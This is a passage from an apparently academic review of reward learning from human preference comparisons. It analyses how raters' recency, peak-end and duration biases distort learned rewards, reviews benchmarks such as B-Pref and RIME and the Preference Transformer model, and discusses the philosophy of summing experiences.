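A rater could both look ahead and give recent steps more weight, and would then show a preference in both comparisons. A peak–end rater would prefer the later position in the second comparison only if moving the good step changed the final reward. It doesn't here, because both routes end on the same rough ground.

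These comparisons are easy to set up on a grid but harder with a robot. A robot that stumbles late in a clip is usually less steady at the end than one that stumbled early and recovered, so reordering the steps tends to change the last state too.

Knox and colleagues' published dataset should contain some suitable pairs, because they sampled some pairs of clips with the same first state but different last states, and others with the same first and last states. Researchers could reanalyse the pairs with matching step rewards or matching totals. This would probably reveal more about looking ahead than about recency, because the clips are only three moves long and can be reordered in only a few ways.

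## What each way of judging does to the learned reward

Reward-learning programs find the per-step reward whose sums over clips best match people's choices, even if people don't judge clips by adding up reward. The learned reward sometimes leads to the same behaviour as the true one, but it can also lead to much worse behaviour.

For simple raters, algebra shows how each way of judging changes the learned reward. The derivations below assume that the rater values each step correctly and goes wrong only in combining the steps, that the program has unlimited comparisons, and that its learned reward r̂ depends only on the current state and action. Clips are equally long unless stated otherwise. Real raters and programs won't meet these conditions exactly, so the results are a better guide to the direction of each error than to its size.

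### Recency weighting when any step can come anywhere

A rater with recency weighting scores a clip by Σ w_t r_t, where w_t = γ^(H−t). Suppose that every kind of state is equally likely at every position in a clip, and that each step is independent of the others. The learned reward has to give a state the same value wherever it appears. If the program minimises the squared error in its clip scores, the error splits into a separate term for each position, and the best compromise is

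r̂(s) = w̄ r(s)

where w̄ is the average of the weights. (Adding a constant to r̂ would again make no difference to the predicted choices.) With γ = 0.9, w̄ is about 0.20 for a clip of 50 steps and 0.37 for a clip of 25. An agent that maximises a fifth of the true reward behaves just like one that maximises all of it, so here recency weighting does no lasting harm.

In practice, programs minimise the cross-entropy loss, which gives an r̂ that is only roughly proportional to r. This r̂ still ranks the states correctly, because a better state at any position makes a clip more likely to win.

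The drawback is that the program needs more comparisons. If the differences between clips are roughly normally distributed, a rater with γ = 0.9 and no other failing will pick the clip with the smaller total in about 29% of pairs of 50-step clips and 20% of pairs of 25-step clips. Asking about the same pair again wouldn't help, because the rater would repeat the mistake. But across many different pairs, each kind of state comes late as often as early, so the mistakes cancel out.

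### Recency weighting when states keep to their places

The mistakes don't cancel out if some states always come early and others always come late. Suppose a three-step clip may contain a success worth 10, possible only at the first step, or a success worth 9, possible only at the third. All other steps are worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the rater scores the early success at 8.1 and the late one at 9.

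The program can reproduce these scores exactly by setting r̂ to 8.1 for the early success and 9 for the late one. An agent that can get only one of the two will then choose the late success, although it is worth less. Further comparisons will only make the program more confident in the wrong values, because no answer contradicts them.

In general, a state that appears only at position t gets a learned reward of γ^(H−t) r(s). Even at the slow rate of forgetting that Vestergaard and Schultz measured with coins, a success worth 10 at the start of a two-second clip would count for about 8.5 and rank below a success worth 9 at the end. It would still rank above a late success worth 8, so the error matters only when the alternatives are close.

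Cutting clips at random from longer runs mostly solves the problem, because the same state then appears near the start of some clips and near the end of others. The exceptions are the beginning and end of a run, because the first state can only be the first step of a clip and the last state can only be the last step. With γ = 0.9 and 50-step clips, a state in the middle of a run has an average weight of 0.20, while the final state has a weight of 1. As a rough guide, a reward that comes only when a run finishes, such as a bonus for reaching the goal, will count about five times as much as it should relative to rewards in the middle.

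When raters compare whole runs, a state's position in the clip is also its position in the run, which can be closely linked to the state itself. In *STAIR*, a study of tasks with several stages, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a single state how many steps into a run it occurred. The runs came from skilled policies for opening a door, a drawer and a window with a simulated robot arm, and the classifier was right 81% of the time. If raters compared whole runs like these, most of their recency weighting would pass into the learned reward.

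Random cutting also leaves a subtler error, because the steps in a clip aren't independent. Suppose a run consists of an approach worth nothing, a success worth 10 and an aftermath worth nothing. The rater gives 10 to a two-step clip of the approach and the success, but 9 to one of the success and the aftermath. Both clips contain the success, so the program can match both scores only by making the approach worth 1 more than the aftermath. If the data also include clips that stay in the approach and clips that stay in the aftermath, a least-squares fit reduces the gap to 0.2. The agent still has a slight incentive to linger before a success rather than after it.

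### A preference for later stages

In another experiment, Luan and colleagues showed people pairs of 20-step clips from skilled attempts at opening the window and asked which clip did more to achieve the task. People tended to prefer the clip that started later in the attempt.

A preference for the later clip is easy to mistake for recency weighting, which concerns the moments within a clip. A rater who adds up rewards would also prefer the later clip if the arm earns more as it gets closer to finishing, and so would a rater who looks ahead. The result therefore doesn't favour any of the accounts, but it does suggest how comparisons can be wasted. If people always prefer pulling the handle to reaching for it, comparing the two doesn't show how best to do either.

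Luan and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which, whenever two actions come from different stages, the stages alone decide which is preferred. With 100 equally common stages, only about one random pair in 100 shows two actions from the same stage, and only those pairs help the agent choose between actions. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of stages. It would grow only in proportion to the number of stages if both actions in every pair came from the same stage. The learned reward is still correct in this case, but the program takes much longer to learn it.

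### Extra weight on the best or worst moment

Peak weighting does more damage, because it changes how much a large reward counts relative to a small one. A convenient way to model it is with a smooth maximum,

M(σ) = (1/κ) log[(1/H) Σ exp(κ r_t)]

where κ sets how much the best moment dominates. As κ approaches zero, M approaches the plain average, and as κ grows, it approaches the single best reward.

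The logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores, and H is the same for every clip. A rater who always picks the clip with the larger M therefore ranks clips exactly as the sum of exp(κ r_t) does. Because that is a sum of per-step values, the program can reproduce every one of the rater's answers with

r̂ = exp(κ r)

With κ = 1, for example, a clip with rewards of 0 and 3 scores 1 + 20.1 = 21.1, while a clip with rewards of 2 and 2 scores 7.4 + 7.4 = 14.8. The rater prefers the first clip, and the learned reward is also higher for it, although its true total is 3 and the second clip's is 4.

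Extra weight on the *worst* moment has the opposite effect. The corresponding smooth minimum ranks clips in the same order as the sum of −exp(−κ r_t). A clip with rewards of −2 and −2 ranks above one with rewards of −3 and 0 because its worst moment is milder, even though its true total is lower. The table shows both distortions for κ = 1, with a constant added so that a reward of zero stays at zero.

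| True reward | Learned, if the best moments dominate | Learned, if the worst moments dominate |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.95 | −19.1 |
| −2 | −0.86 | −6.4 |
| −1 | −0.63 | −1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximises the middle column will gamble. It will prefer an even chance of 3 or nothing, with an average learned reward of 9.5, to a certain 2, with a learned reward of 6.4. It also has little reason to avoid very bad outcomes, since the learned reward for −3 is barely lower than for −1. An agent that maximises the right-hand column will be too cautious. It will accept a certain loss of 2 to avoid an even chance of losing 3 or nothing, and a walking robot trained this way might shuffle along rather than risk a stumble. If raters judge by the most extreme moment, good or bad, the learned reward will exaggerate differences at both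 ends of the scale and shrink those in the middle.

The usual check on a reward model is how well it predicts answers it wasn't trained on. Here the distorted reward would predict them perfectly. Noisy raters' answers would show some trace of the distortion, because the frequency of their choices would depend on the difference in M rather than on the difference between the sums of exponentials. Detecting that trace would require many answers to similar pairs.

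A rater who looks only at the single best moment is harder to fit. If rewards come in four levels and clips have 50 steps, one step at a given level has to outweigh 50 steps at the level below, so the learned rewards might be 0, 1, 51 and 2,551. The reward networks in B-Pref can output only values between −1 and 1, and scaling the rewards to that range would make the three lower levels almost indistinguishable.

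The peak–end rule combines the peak with the end, and in one case the combined effect has a simple form. Suppose that rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the rater scores each clip by the average of its highest and last rewards. The least-squares fit for a step with true reward x is then proportional to

x + x^H

plus a constant. The first term comes from the end and the second from the peak. The end's contribution is proportional to the true reward, for the same reason that recency weighting was harmless when any step could come anywhere. The peak's contribution is close to zero for most steps and rises steeply for the very best. In five-step clips, improving a step from 0.9 to 1 counts almost as much as improving it from 0 to 0.5. In fifty-step clips, it counts for more than improving a step from 0 to 0.9.

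When clips are cut at random, the peak effect is a bigger problem than the end effect. Random cutting puts each state at different positions in different clips, which removes most of the distortion from the end, but a peak has the same influence wherever it comes.

### Neglecting duration

Duration neglect distorts the learned reward when clips differ in length. In the cold-water experiments, the longer trial was the shorter one plus 30 seconds of milder pain, and most people chose to repeat the longer one. A program that fitted a summed reward to those choices would have to assign a positive reward to the extra 30 seconds.

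Two thirds of the participants (46 of 69) chose the longer trial. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a lead in total reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. Each second of mild pain would therefore have a learned reward of about +0.023.

The program might still learn that a painless second is better than a mildly painful one. But the wrong sign matters whenever the agent can affect how long something lasts. If an agent with this reward could either end an episode or prolong mild pain, it would prolong the pain for as long as it could.

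No summed reward can match a rater who ignores duration completely. Such a rater has no preference between one second at a steady level of pain and two seconds at the same level. To reproduce this, r̂ at that level would have to equal twice itself, so it would have to be zero. The same is true at every level of pain, so r̂ couldn't distinguish mild pain from severe pain. The program will fit a compromise that depends on the mixture of clip lengths in its data.

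Using clips of equal length hides this problem without solving it. The average and the sum then rank clips the same way, so the program can match the rater's choices perfectly. But, as with Knox and colleagues' delivery van, those choices don't determine where zero lies on the scale, and the agent needs to know this when it can decide how long a run lasts. Lee and colleagues compare only clips of equal length in B-Pref. Such a benchmark will show no harm from duration neglect if its episodes also have a fixed length.

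### Raters who look ahead

A model that sums rewards over a clip can exactly reproduce the choices of raters who judge by regret, because a clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its moves. The learned reward for each move would then be minus its regret. In the van example, a move towards the destination would get 0 and a move away would get −2, although both have a true reward of −1.

These numbers don't describe the reward correctly, but an agent that maximises them will avoid every mistake and so behave as well as possible. The agent can still go wrong if the program shifts the zero point by adding a large enough constant to the reward for every move. A move away and a move back add up to −2, so with a constant above 1 the agent would gain reward by driving around forever. The learned values are also specific to one map. If the destination moves, the same turn at the same corner may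 go from good to bad, while the true reward for driving stays the same.

### Tests with simulated raters

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The myopic rater always picks the clip with the higher recency-weighted score. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight in the 50-step walking clips and about 70% in the 25-step robot-arm clips.

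Lee and colleagues report that both algorithms did fairly well when raters answered correctly and often did badly when raters made random errors. They simulated these errors either by flipping one answer in ten or by sampling answers from the Bradley–Terry model. In discussing the results, they don't single out any drop in performance with the myopic rater.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports separate results for the myopic rater. The paper compares the RIME algorithm, which tries to filter out wrong answers, with PEBBLE and MRN. The table shows PEBBLE's results with a rater who adds up correctly, with the myopic rater, and with a rater who adds up correctly but whose answers have a 30% chance of being flipped. The figures are total reward per episode for the walking tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and the percentage of successful attempts for the robot-arm tasks.

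| Task | Adds up correctly | Recency weighting, γ = 0.9 | 30% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 623 | 125 |
| Button Press | 100% | 99.8% | 22% |
| Hammer | 37% | 48% | 9% |

Recency weighting made little difference except perhaps on Walker, where the score fell by 13%. That drop could easily be due to chance, since the first two columns come from only five runs each and the scores with the myopic rater varied widely. Across three algorithms and four tasks, results with the myopic rater were worse in six cases, better in four and the same in two. The flipped answers did far more harm, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed two to four times as many comparisons at that error rate as at low error rates.

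The difference is striking because a rater with γ = 0.9 would also get about 29% of 50-step pairs wrong if every step were independent. One likely reason for the difference is that the rater made far fewer mistakes than that. A robot that walks well at the end of a short clip was probably walking well at the start, so it hardly matters which part the rater remembers. If half of the variation in step rewards comes from some clips being better throughout, the share of wrong answers falls to about 6%. Another reason is that the program cuts clips from different points in a run, so many of the remaining mistakes cancel out.

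B-Pref's tasks give some reward at every step, so they are easy tests for a program that learns from a myopic rater. Lee and colleagues leave tasks with rare rewards for future work. Recency weighting should do more harm in those tasks, especially if the only reward comes at the end of a run. None of B-Pref's simulated raters gives extra weight to peaks, so the results don't cover that distortion, which should be harder to remove than recency weighting.

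Other tests of robustness don't fill the gap. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses simulated users who label single clips as good or bad, and it corrupts each label with one of five kinds of error chosen at random. One of the five is recency weighting, with γ set to 0.9 or 0.85. The errors altered 16% of labels at the lower setting and 28% at the higher one. The method largely kept its advantage over the other methods, but because the errors were mixed, we can't tell how much harm the recency weighting did.

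Luan and colleagues' remedy for mismatched stages is to choose pairs of clips from the same stage. They tested it with a simulated rater who always picks the clip with the larger total reward. On a door-opening task, their method succeeded 52% of the time after 500 comparisons, compared with 20% for PEBBLE. After 5,000 comparisons, the figures were 100% and 86%. This supports their argument about wasted comparisons but doesn't show how well either method would work with a rater who favours endings or peaks.

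### Simulated raters and real ones

Cheng and colleagues also collected comparisons from five students in other fields who knew nothing about robotics. They told the students only that the aim was to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student answered 100 comparisons for each algorithm, without knowing which algorithm had produced a given pair. The students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand for backflips nearly 40% of the time. Random answers would have disagreed with it about half the time.

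Yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row from those answers, and it did much better than PEBBLE. In the simulations, flipping only 30% of answers at random had seriously damaged RIME's performance on several tasks when it had no extra comparisons to compensate. With 500 comparisons, its score on Walker fell from 909 with 10% of answers flipped to 493 with 30% flipped. The students' disagreements therefore probably weren't mostly random, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

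The students' disagreements with the experts' formula may have followed a pattern that was still useful for learning. Students who looked ahead, for instance, might prefer a robot that was about to complete a flip to one that had collected more reward so far. Others may have given a clean landing more weight than the formula does, in which case some of the "errors" would be faults in the formula. Cheng and colleagues only count the disagreements, so they can't tell these explanations apart. They acknowledge that the gap between B-Pref's simulated errors and those of real people needs more study.

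Whether filtering can help also depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. RIME drops an answer from training if its current reward model assigns it too low a probability, and reverses the answer if that probability is below about one in a thousand. This makes sense if wrong answers are scattered and right ones agree with each other. But if most raters give extra weight to peaks, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the answers it rates least likely may come from the few raters who add up correctly. The filter could then make the bias worse.

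Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is a simpler correction, but it also cannot fix errors that all lean in one direction. Lee and colleagues tried the equivalent with the simulated rater who flips one answer in ten. It helped only marginally, even though random flips are the kind of error it allows for.

### How large an error the agent can tolerate

Cheng and colleagues prove a general limit on how much errors in the learned reward can affect the agent's estimates of how much reward a policy will collect. If the learned reward differs from the true one by at most δ per step, on average over the states and actions the policy encounters, those estimates are wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average, where γ is now the agent's own discount factor. With the usual γ of 0.99, the limit is 100δ, so small errors can add up over a long run, but only to a bounded total.

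However, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, because an error matters when it changes which option ranks first. When any step could come at any position, recency weighting shrank every reward to a fifth of its true value, and the best policy stayed the same. In the three-step example, the learned reward was wrong about only one kind of state, by 1.9 out of 10, and the agent made the wrong choice. Cheng and colleagues' limit also applies only to what the current policy encounters. As the agent improves, it reaches new states where the learned reward may be much less accurate, and a reward that exaggerates peaks will steer it towards the states where the exaggeration is greatest.

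A small change in people's choices can also correspond to a large change in the learned reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, choosing a clip 99% of the time implies a reward lead of 4.6, while choosing it 99.9% of the time implies 6.9. The lead grows by half, though fewer than one answer in a hundred changes. Going from 50% to 51% changes the lead by only 0.04. A slight bias can therefore distort the size of the learned reward most on the pairs that raters find easiest, where it would be hardest to notice from their answers.

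## Whether weighting the peak and the end is a mistake

Calling a learned reward distorted assumes that the true value of a clip is the sum of its rewards. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a sum is the right standard even for human experience, and it clearly isn't for some robot tasks.

### The case for adding up the moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, list three conditions that the value of an experience should meet:

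1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the value of an episode unchanged.
2. Making any moment better never makes the whole episode worse.
3. Replacing part of an episode with something better makes the whole episode better.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three (and a technical assumption about continuity) must rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t. The function v never decreases, and it gives zero for a neutral feeling. Under this formula, duration always counts and the order of the moments makes no difference.

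The first two conditions are enough to show that choosing the longer cold-water trial is a mistake. By condition 1, adding half a minute of feeling nothing to the short trial leaves its value the same. By condition 2, making that half-minute mildly painful can't improve the trial, so the long trial can't be better than the short one. The peak–end rule violates condition 1. On the students' average figures, the short trial has a discomfort score of 8.4, and adding half a minute of nothing would cut this to 4.2. Making the half-minute painful raises the score only to about 7.1, which is still below the short trial's 8.4.

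Comparing clips of equal length never tests condition 1, but the peak–end rule also breaks condition 3. Suppose one clip begins with rewards of −5 and −5, and another with −8 and 0. A peak–end rater prefers the second beginning, scoring it −4 and the first −5. If both clips then continue with a reward of −3, the rater prefers the first clip, scoring it −4 and the second −5.5. Recency weighting doesn't cause such reversals between beginnings of equal length, because the same continuation shrinks both scores by the same factor. It does break condition 1, because a neutral stretch at the end shrinks the score of everything before it.

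The three conditions allow some extra weight on peaks, because the function v can rise steeply enough for a second of agony to count for more than an hour of mild discomfort. A rater who uses the smooth maximum, for instance, ranks equally long clips consistently with the formula. To make v a straight line, Kahneman and colleagues need a further condition, that the ranking of two episodes must not change if both improve by the same amount for the same length of time. Extra weight on intense moments is therefore a mistake only if the numbers already measure how much each moment matters.

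People seem to accept these principles when they see them applied. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, almost everyone who chose between descriptions of a long and a short trial picked the short one. When people judged descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak–end rule. Practice doesn't seem to help. In another experiment, people heard ten seconds of unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to choose the longer noise to hear again, and this didn't change over ten decisions.

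Kahneman and colleagues argue that people's choices are not always the best guide to what is good for them. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters, even though one of them hurts him.

The theory's weak point is how much u(t) has to include. A strenuous afternoon walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, so the value of the afternoon seems to depend on the morning. The theory can allow for this only if the walk itself feels different. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) expresses doubt that researchers can easily find real episodes that are independent of others and whose measurements capture everything relevant. Kahneman and his co-authors also limit their claim to cases where someone has already decided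 that experience is what matters.

### Prolonging a painful procedure

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure should stop at once or let the pain tail off, so that the patient remembers it as less bad. He reports that Kahneman couldn't bring himself to recommend the extra pain, and Broome can't either. But Broome thinks we should respect someone's preference for a short concert that ends soon after its best piece over a longer one with a duller finish. He explains that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes, while enjoyment matters because it is good for the person who has it, so that person's own valuation counts. He concedes that this asymmetry probably can't be worked out coherently. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, denies that the experiments pose a serious ethical dilemma for doctors.

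Remembering a procedure as less unpleasant may also have later benefits. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, points out that patients with milder memories of it may be more willing to return for screening, which can catch a disease early. Someone who judges an experience by adding up its moments could accept this argument, because it trades a few minutes of discomfort now for less suffering later. But the argument depends on more patients returning, and the colonoscopy trial gave only modest evidence that they do.

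Armitage's main objection concerns consent. Patients would probably want to know that a doctor was prolonging their discomfort for no immediate medical benefit, but telling them might destroy the effect, and the trial didn't test whether it would. He doesn't think doctors can defend the practice as a nudge, because patients who don't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them. He also rejects the defence of double effect, which can excuse a harm that a doctor foresees but doesn't intend, because here the doctor intends the discomfort as the means to a better memory, and there are other ways to encourage patients to return.

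Reducing the worst pain with better pain relief would avoid most of this conflict, since it improves both the total and the memory.

### The case for judging the whole

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students to choose between free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of the 82 who preferred the French restaurant, 80% wanted to go there in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57% put the French dinner second. Neither dinner had happened yet, so a faulty memory of them can't have distorted the choice.

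This preference for improvement depends on seeing the events as one sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule a weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. 43 chose to see the aunt first when the weekends were consecutive, but only 25 did when they were six months apart. The moments in a short clip are much closer together than consecutive weekends.

People also care about how good events are spread out. In another test, 51 visitors chose between plans for five Saturday nights. When the other four nights were dinners at home, 88% preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 49% preferred the third. No weighted sum of the five nights can explain this change, because the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both plans.

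Loewenstein and Prelec model such choices by adding two terms to the sum of the utilities u_t:

value = Σ u_t + β Σ d_t + σ Σ |d_t|

Here d_t is the total that an evenly spread sequence would have delivered by time t, minus the total actually delivered. A positive β means that people prefer sequences that improve, and a negative σ means that they prefer sequences that are evenly spread. Suppose a dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2, with β = 0.2 and σ = −0.3. Without the lobster, having the French dinner third scores 0.64 and having it first scores 0. With the lobster, the scores are 2.60 and 2.56, so the gap shrinks, much as the visitors' preference did.

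These results are a bigger problem for anyone who adds up events than for Kahneman and colleagues, who add up feelings. Looking forward to a dinner is pleasant, so postponing it may add pleasant moments. Loewenstein and Prelec list anticipation as one explanation. They also suggest that people may imagine looking back on the sequence, in which case recency could affect even choices made in advance.

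The preference for improvement is also less general than the dinners suggest. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, had 100 people awaiting jury duty spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Averaged across the three, 47% of the schedules were roughly even, 26% improved and 27% got worse. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that choosing between ready-made sequences draws attention to the trend. Raters make this kind of choice, so they may well favour improvement. People may also mentally extend a sequence, reading 2, 3, 4 as 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. A rater who does this is still adding up the values, but over a longer stretch than the clip shows.

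Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, explains the taste for improvement by the appeal of pleasant surprises. He proposes that people and other agents choose goals by *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors they expect. A prediction error is the gap between what an agent gets and what it had estimated:

δ_t = r_t + γ V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

where V̂ is the agent's estimate of a state's value. As an agent approaches a goal, V̂ rises and each step brings a positive error, so a sequence that keeps improving should be attractive.

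This explanation requires people to expect too little of the improving sequence. In the discounted sum of the errors, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving V(s_0) − V̂(s_0), the true value of the sequence minus the estimate at its start. If two sequences start from the same estimate, expected prediction error therefore ranks them exactly as discounted reward does, which favours getting the larger rewards early. Improvement wins only if the starting estimates differ in the right way. For example, someone who assumes that every year's pay will match the first expects a total of 3 from the sequence 1, 2, 3 and 9 from 3, 2, 1. Both pay 6, so the first is better than expected and the second worse. But Loewenstein and Prelec's participants saw each whole sequence before choosing, which left little room for surprise.

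In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) raises a deeper, philosophical objection to adding up momentary well-being. He compares two lives with equal sums. One rises from a deprived childhood to a contented old age, and the other starts happily and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the rising life to be better.

Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are connected, and that later years don't simply count for more. He suspects that a politician who could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, wouldn't mind which. An election victory after years of struggle makes the struggle worthwhile, whereas a lottery win might leave the politician just as well off from day to day but make the struggle pointless. Velleman concludes that no formula based on amounts of momentary well-being can give the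 value of a life, even if it takes their order into account. The peak–end rule is such a formula, so his argument doesn't support it.

Other philosophers defend adding up the value of moments. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) holds that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. *Well-Being and Time* argues that a life's story matters only when it affects the person's experience. Many people have the intuition that a life is better if it improves over time, but Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, treats the explanation for this intuition as an open question.

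Even a short clip can contain the kind of connections Velleman describes. A robot that is upside down in mid-air may be halfway through a backflip or about to land on its head, and the value of that moment depends on which. A reward function can assign the two cases different rewards only if the recorded state includes details such as speed and rotation. Kahneman and colleagues similarly require a measure of momentary feeling to include the details that determine the moment's value.

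### Which standard suits which task

A simulated robot feels nothing, so a rater who prefers the clip with the lower total isn't choosing more pain for anyone. Whether the rater is wrong depends on the task. The three conditions are still useful, because we can check whether they hold for a moment's contribution to the task rather than its pleasantness.

The sum over the whole clip is the right standard for distance walked, energy used, points scored and parcels delivered, so a rater who judges these by the peak and the end is mistaken. When a robot has to move an egg without breaking it, only the greatest force it applies at any moment counts, because gentle handling can't make up for squeezing too hard once. In other tasks, only the best moment or the final result counts.

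| Task | What counts | Extra weight on the peak | Extra weight on the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk as far as possible | Sum of the distances | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Move an egg without breaking it | Greatest force | Right | Mistaken |
| Jump as high as possible in several attempts | Best jump | Right | Mistaken |
| Assemble a product | Final state | Mistaken | Right, if the clip shows the finished job |

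The peak–end rule is at best half right for each of these tasks. A rater who follows it will be too lenient towards a robot that breaks the egg early and then moves smoothly, and will give some undeserved credit to one that almost completes an assembly and then drops it.

If a crash ends the run, there can be only one, so a summed reward with a large penalty for crashing is usually enough. But a long enough series of small losses can outweigh any fixed penalty. On a much larger map than the one in Knox and colleagues' delivery task, a van more than about 100 moves from its destination would lose less reward by hitting a nearby sheep than by completing the trip. Designers who find that unacceptable want to judge runs first by their worst moment and only then by their total reward.

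A summed reward can also work for a task that depends on the final state, as long as it rewards *changes* rather than levels. Suppose two robots start with no parts in place and take four steps.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in place after each step | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 1 |
| Sum of the levels | 10 | 12 |
| Change at each step | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +3, +1, 0, −3 |
| Sum of the changes | 4 | 1 |

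Adding up the levels favours robot B, which has taken most of its work apart again, whereas adding up the changes gives the number of parts in place at the end. Rewarding levels can also encourage an agent to linger. Gershman notes that if the end of a maze is rewarding and the game doesn't stop there, an agent that maximises value will stay there and keep collecting the reward.

The same method works for the best of several jumps if the robot is rewarded only for how much each jump beats its previous best. Jumps of 3, 5, 4 and 6 would earn rewards of 3, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 6, the best jump. But the state then has to include the best jump so far, which a single video frame doesn't show.

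Clips often end before the task does. If a clip stops halfway through an assembly, its last state matters only for what it implies about the finished product. Giving that state extra weight is then reasonable, for the same reason as judging by regret.

Some robots act on people who feel the results, for example by lifting a patient out of bed. If the aim is comfort, raters should add up the patient's discomfort over the full length of the lift, though they may not do so unprompted. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic correlated at only 0.05 with the length of the procedure. If the aim is for patients to accept help again, their memory of being lifted matters too. Designers who improve that memory by prolonging the lift will face Armitage's objection about consent.

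## Modelling the rater's weighting or changing how clips are shown

If a task requires raters to add up what happens across a clip but they give extra weight to the peak or the end, designers can accept the answers and fit a richer model of how raters reach them. They can also change what raters see and hear so that the answers come closer to sums. Researchers have tried both, though mostly to address other departures from adding up.

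### Learning the weights from people's choices

Kim and colleagues designed a reward model called Preference Transformer, which scores a clip by

Σ w_t r̂_t

The reward r̂_t depends on everything in the clip up to step t, so a moment's value can change with what came before it. The importance weight w_t depends on the whole clip, including what comes later. The scores then go into the usual logistic formula.

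A transformer is a type of neural network, common in language models, in which each position in a sequence can draw on the others. The first layer of this one looks only backwards and summarises the clip up to each step. From each summary, the network computes a reward r̂_t and two lists of numbers, a query q_t and a key k_t. The better the query of step i matches the key of step t, the more attention step i gives to step t:

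a_it = exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_u exp(q_i · k_u)

These shares add up to 1 for each i. The importance weight of step t is the average share it receives from all H steps:

w_t = (1/H) Σ_i a_it

Nobody tells the network which moments matter. Training adjusts the weights and the rewards together until they predict people's choices.

This model can come very close to the peak–end rule. If a clip has rewards of 0, 0, 8, 1 and 4, weights of ½ on the third and last steps give a score of 6. In another clip, the first ½ can move to wherever the peak is. The weights always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average rather than a sum. This doesn't affect the ranking of equally long clips, the only kind Kim and colleagues used. With clips of different lengths, it would build in duration neglect, because a clip with a constant reward would get the same score however long it lasted.

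When it comes to training the agent, Kim and colleagues drop the weights and use r̂_t alone as the reward.

They tested the model on recordings of simulated robots and compared the clips themselves, arguing that such tasks need feedback from experts. Each clip lasted three seconds, or 100 steps, and they made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each of the 12 sets of recordings. The table shows how well agents did with four different rewards. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of successful attempts.

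| Tasks | True reward | Learned, each step independent | Learned, with memory and equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer did best of the three learned rewards on nine of the 12 sets. In a separate test with 300 comparisons, a one-legged robot trained with it learned to do double backflips. A reward that treated each step independently failed to produce the double backflips, presumably because the robot's current position doesn't show how many times it has turned over.

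These results don't show that people weight moments unequally. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated raters who added up the true reward without error. In the mazes, Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, against 26.3 and 39.0 for the other two models. These raters had no uneven weighting, so the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps a learned reward that was easier for the agent to follow. Uneven weighting by people may have contributed in the hopping and walking tasks, where Preference Transformer had a clear advantage only with human raters, but some of the hopping scores varied by 30 points or more between runs. Kim and colleagues also didn't test a version of their network with equal weights, which would have shown how much the weights contributed.

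In a successful clip from the maze, the weight spiked when the robot turned right towards the goal, and in a failed clip it spiked when the robot flipped over. The learned reward instead rose as the robot got closer to the goal.

The spikes fit the idea that people are sensitive to remarkable moments, but there are other explanations. Turning towards the goal is less rewarding than reaching it, but a rater who was looking ahead would also care about the turn. Raters were instructed to mark down a robot that fell or went the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot, so the spike at the flip may simply reflect that instruction.

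Kim and colleagues don't plot the weights after training on the simulated raters. If the same spikes appeared there too, they wouldn't be evidence about people. The paper also doesn't report the average weight at each position over many clips, which would show whether later steps tend to count for more.

### Giving the reward a memory

Early and colleagues give every step equal weight but let its reward depend on a *hidden state* h, a running record of what has happened so far:

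h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

score = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})

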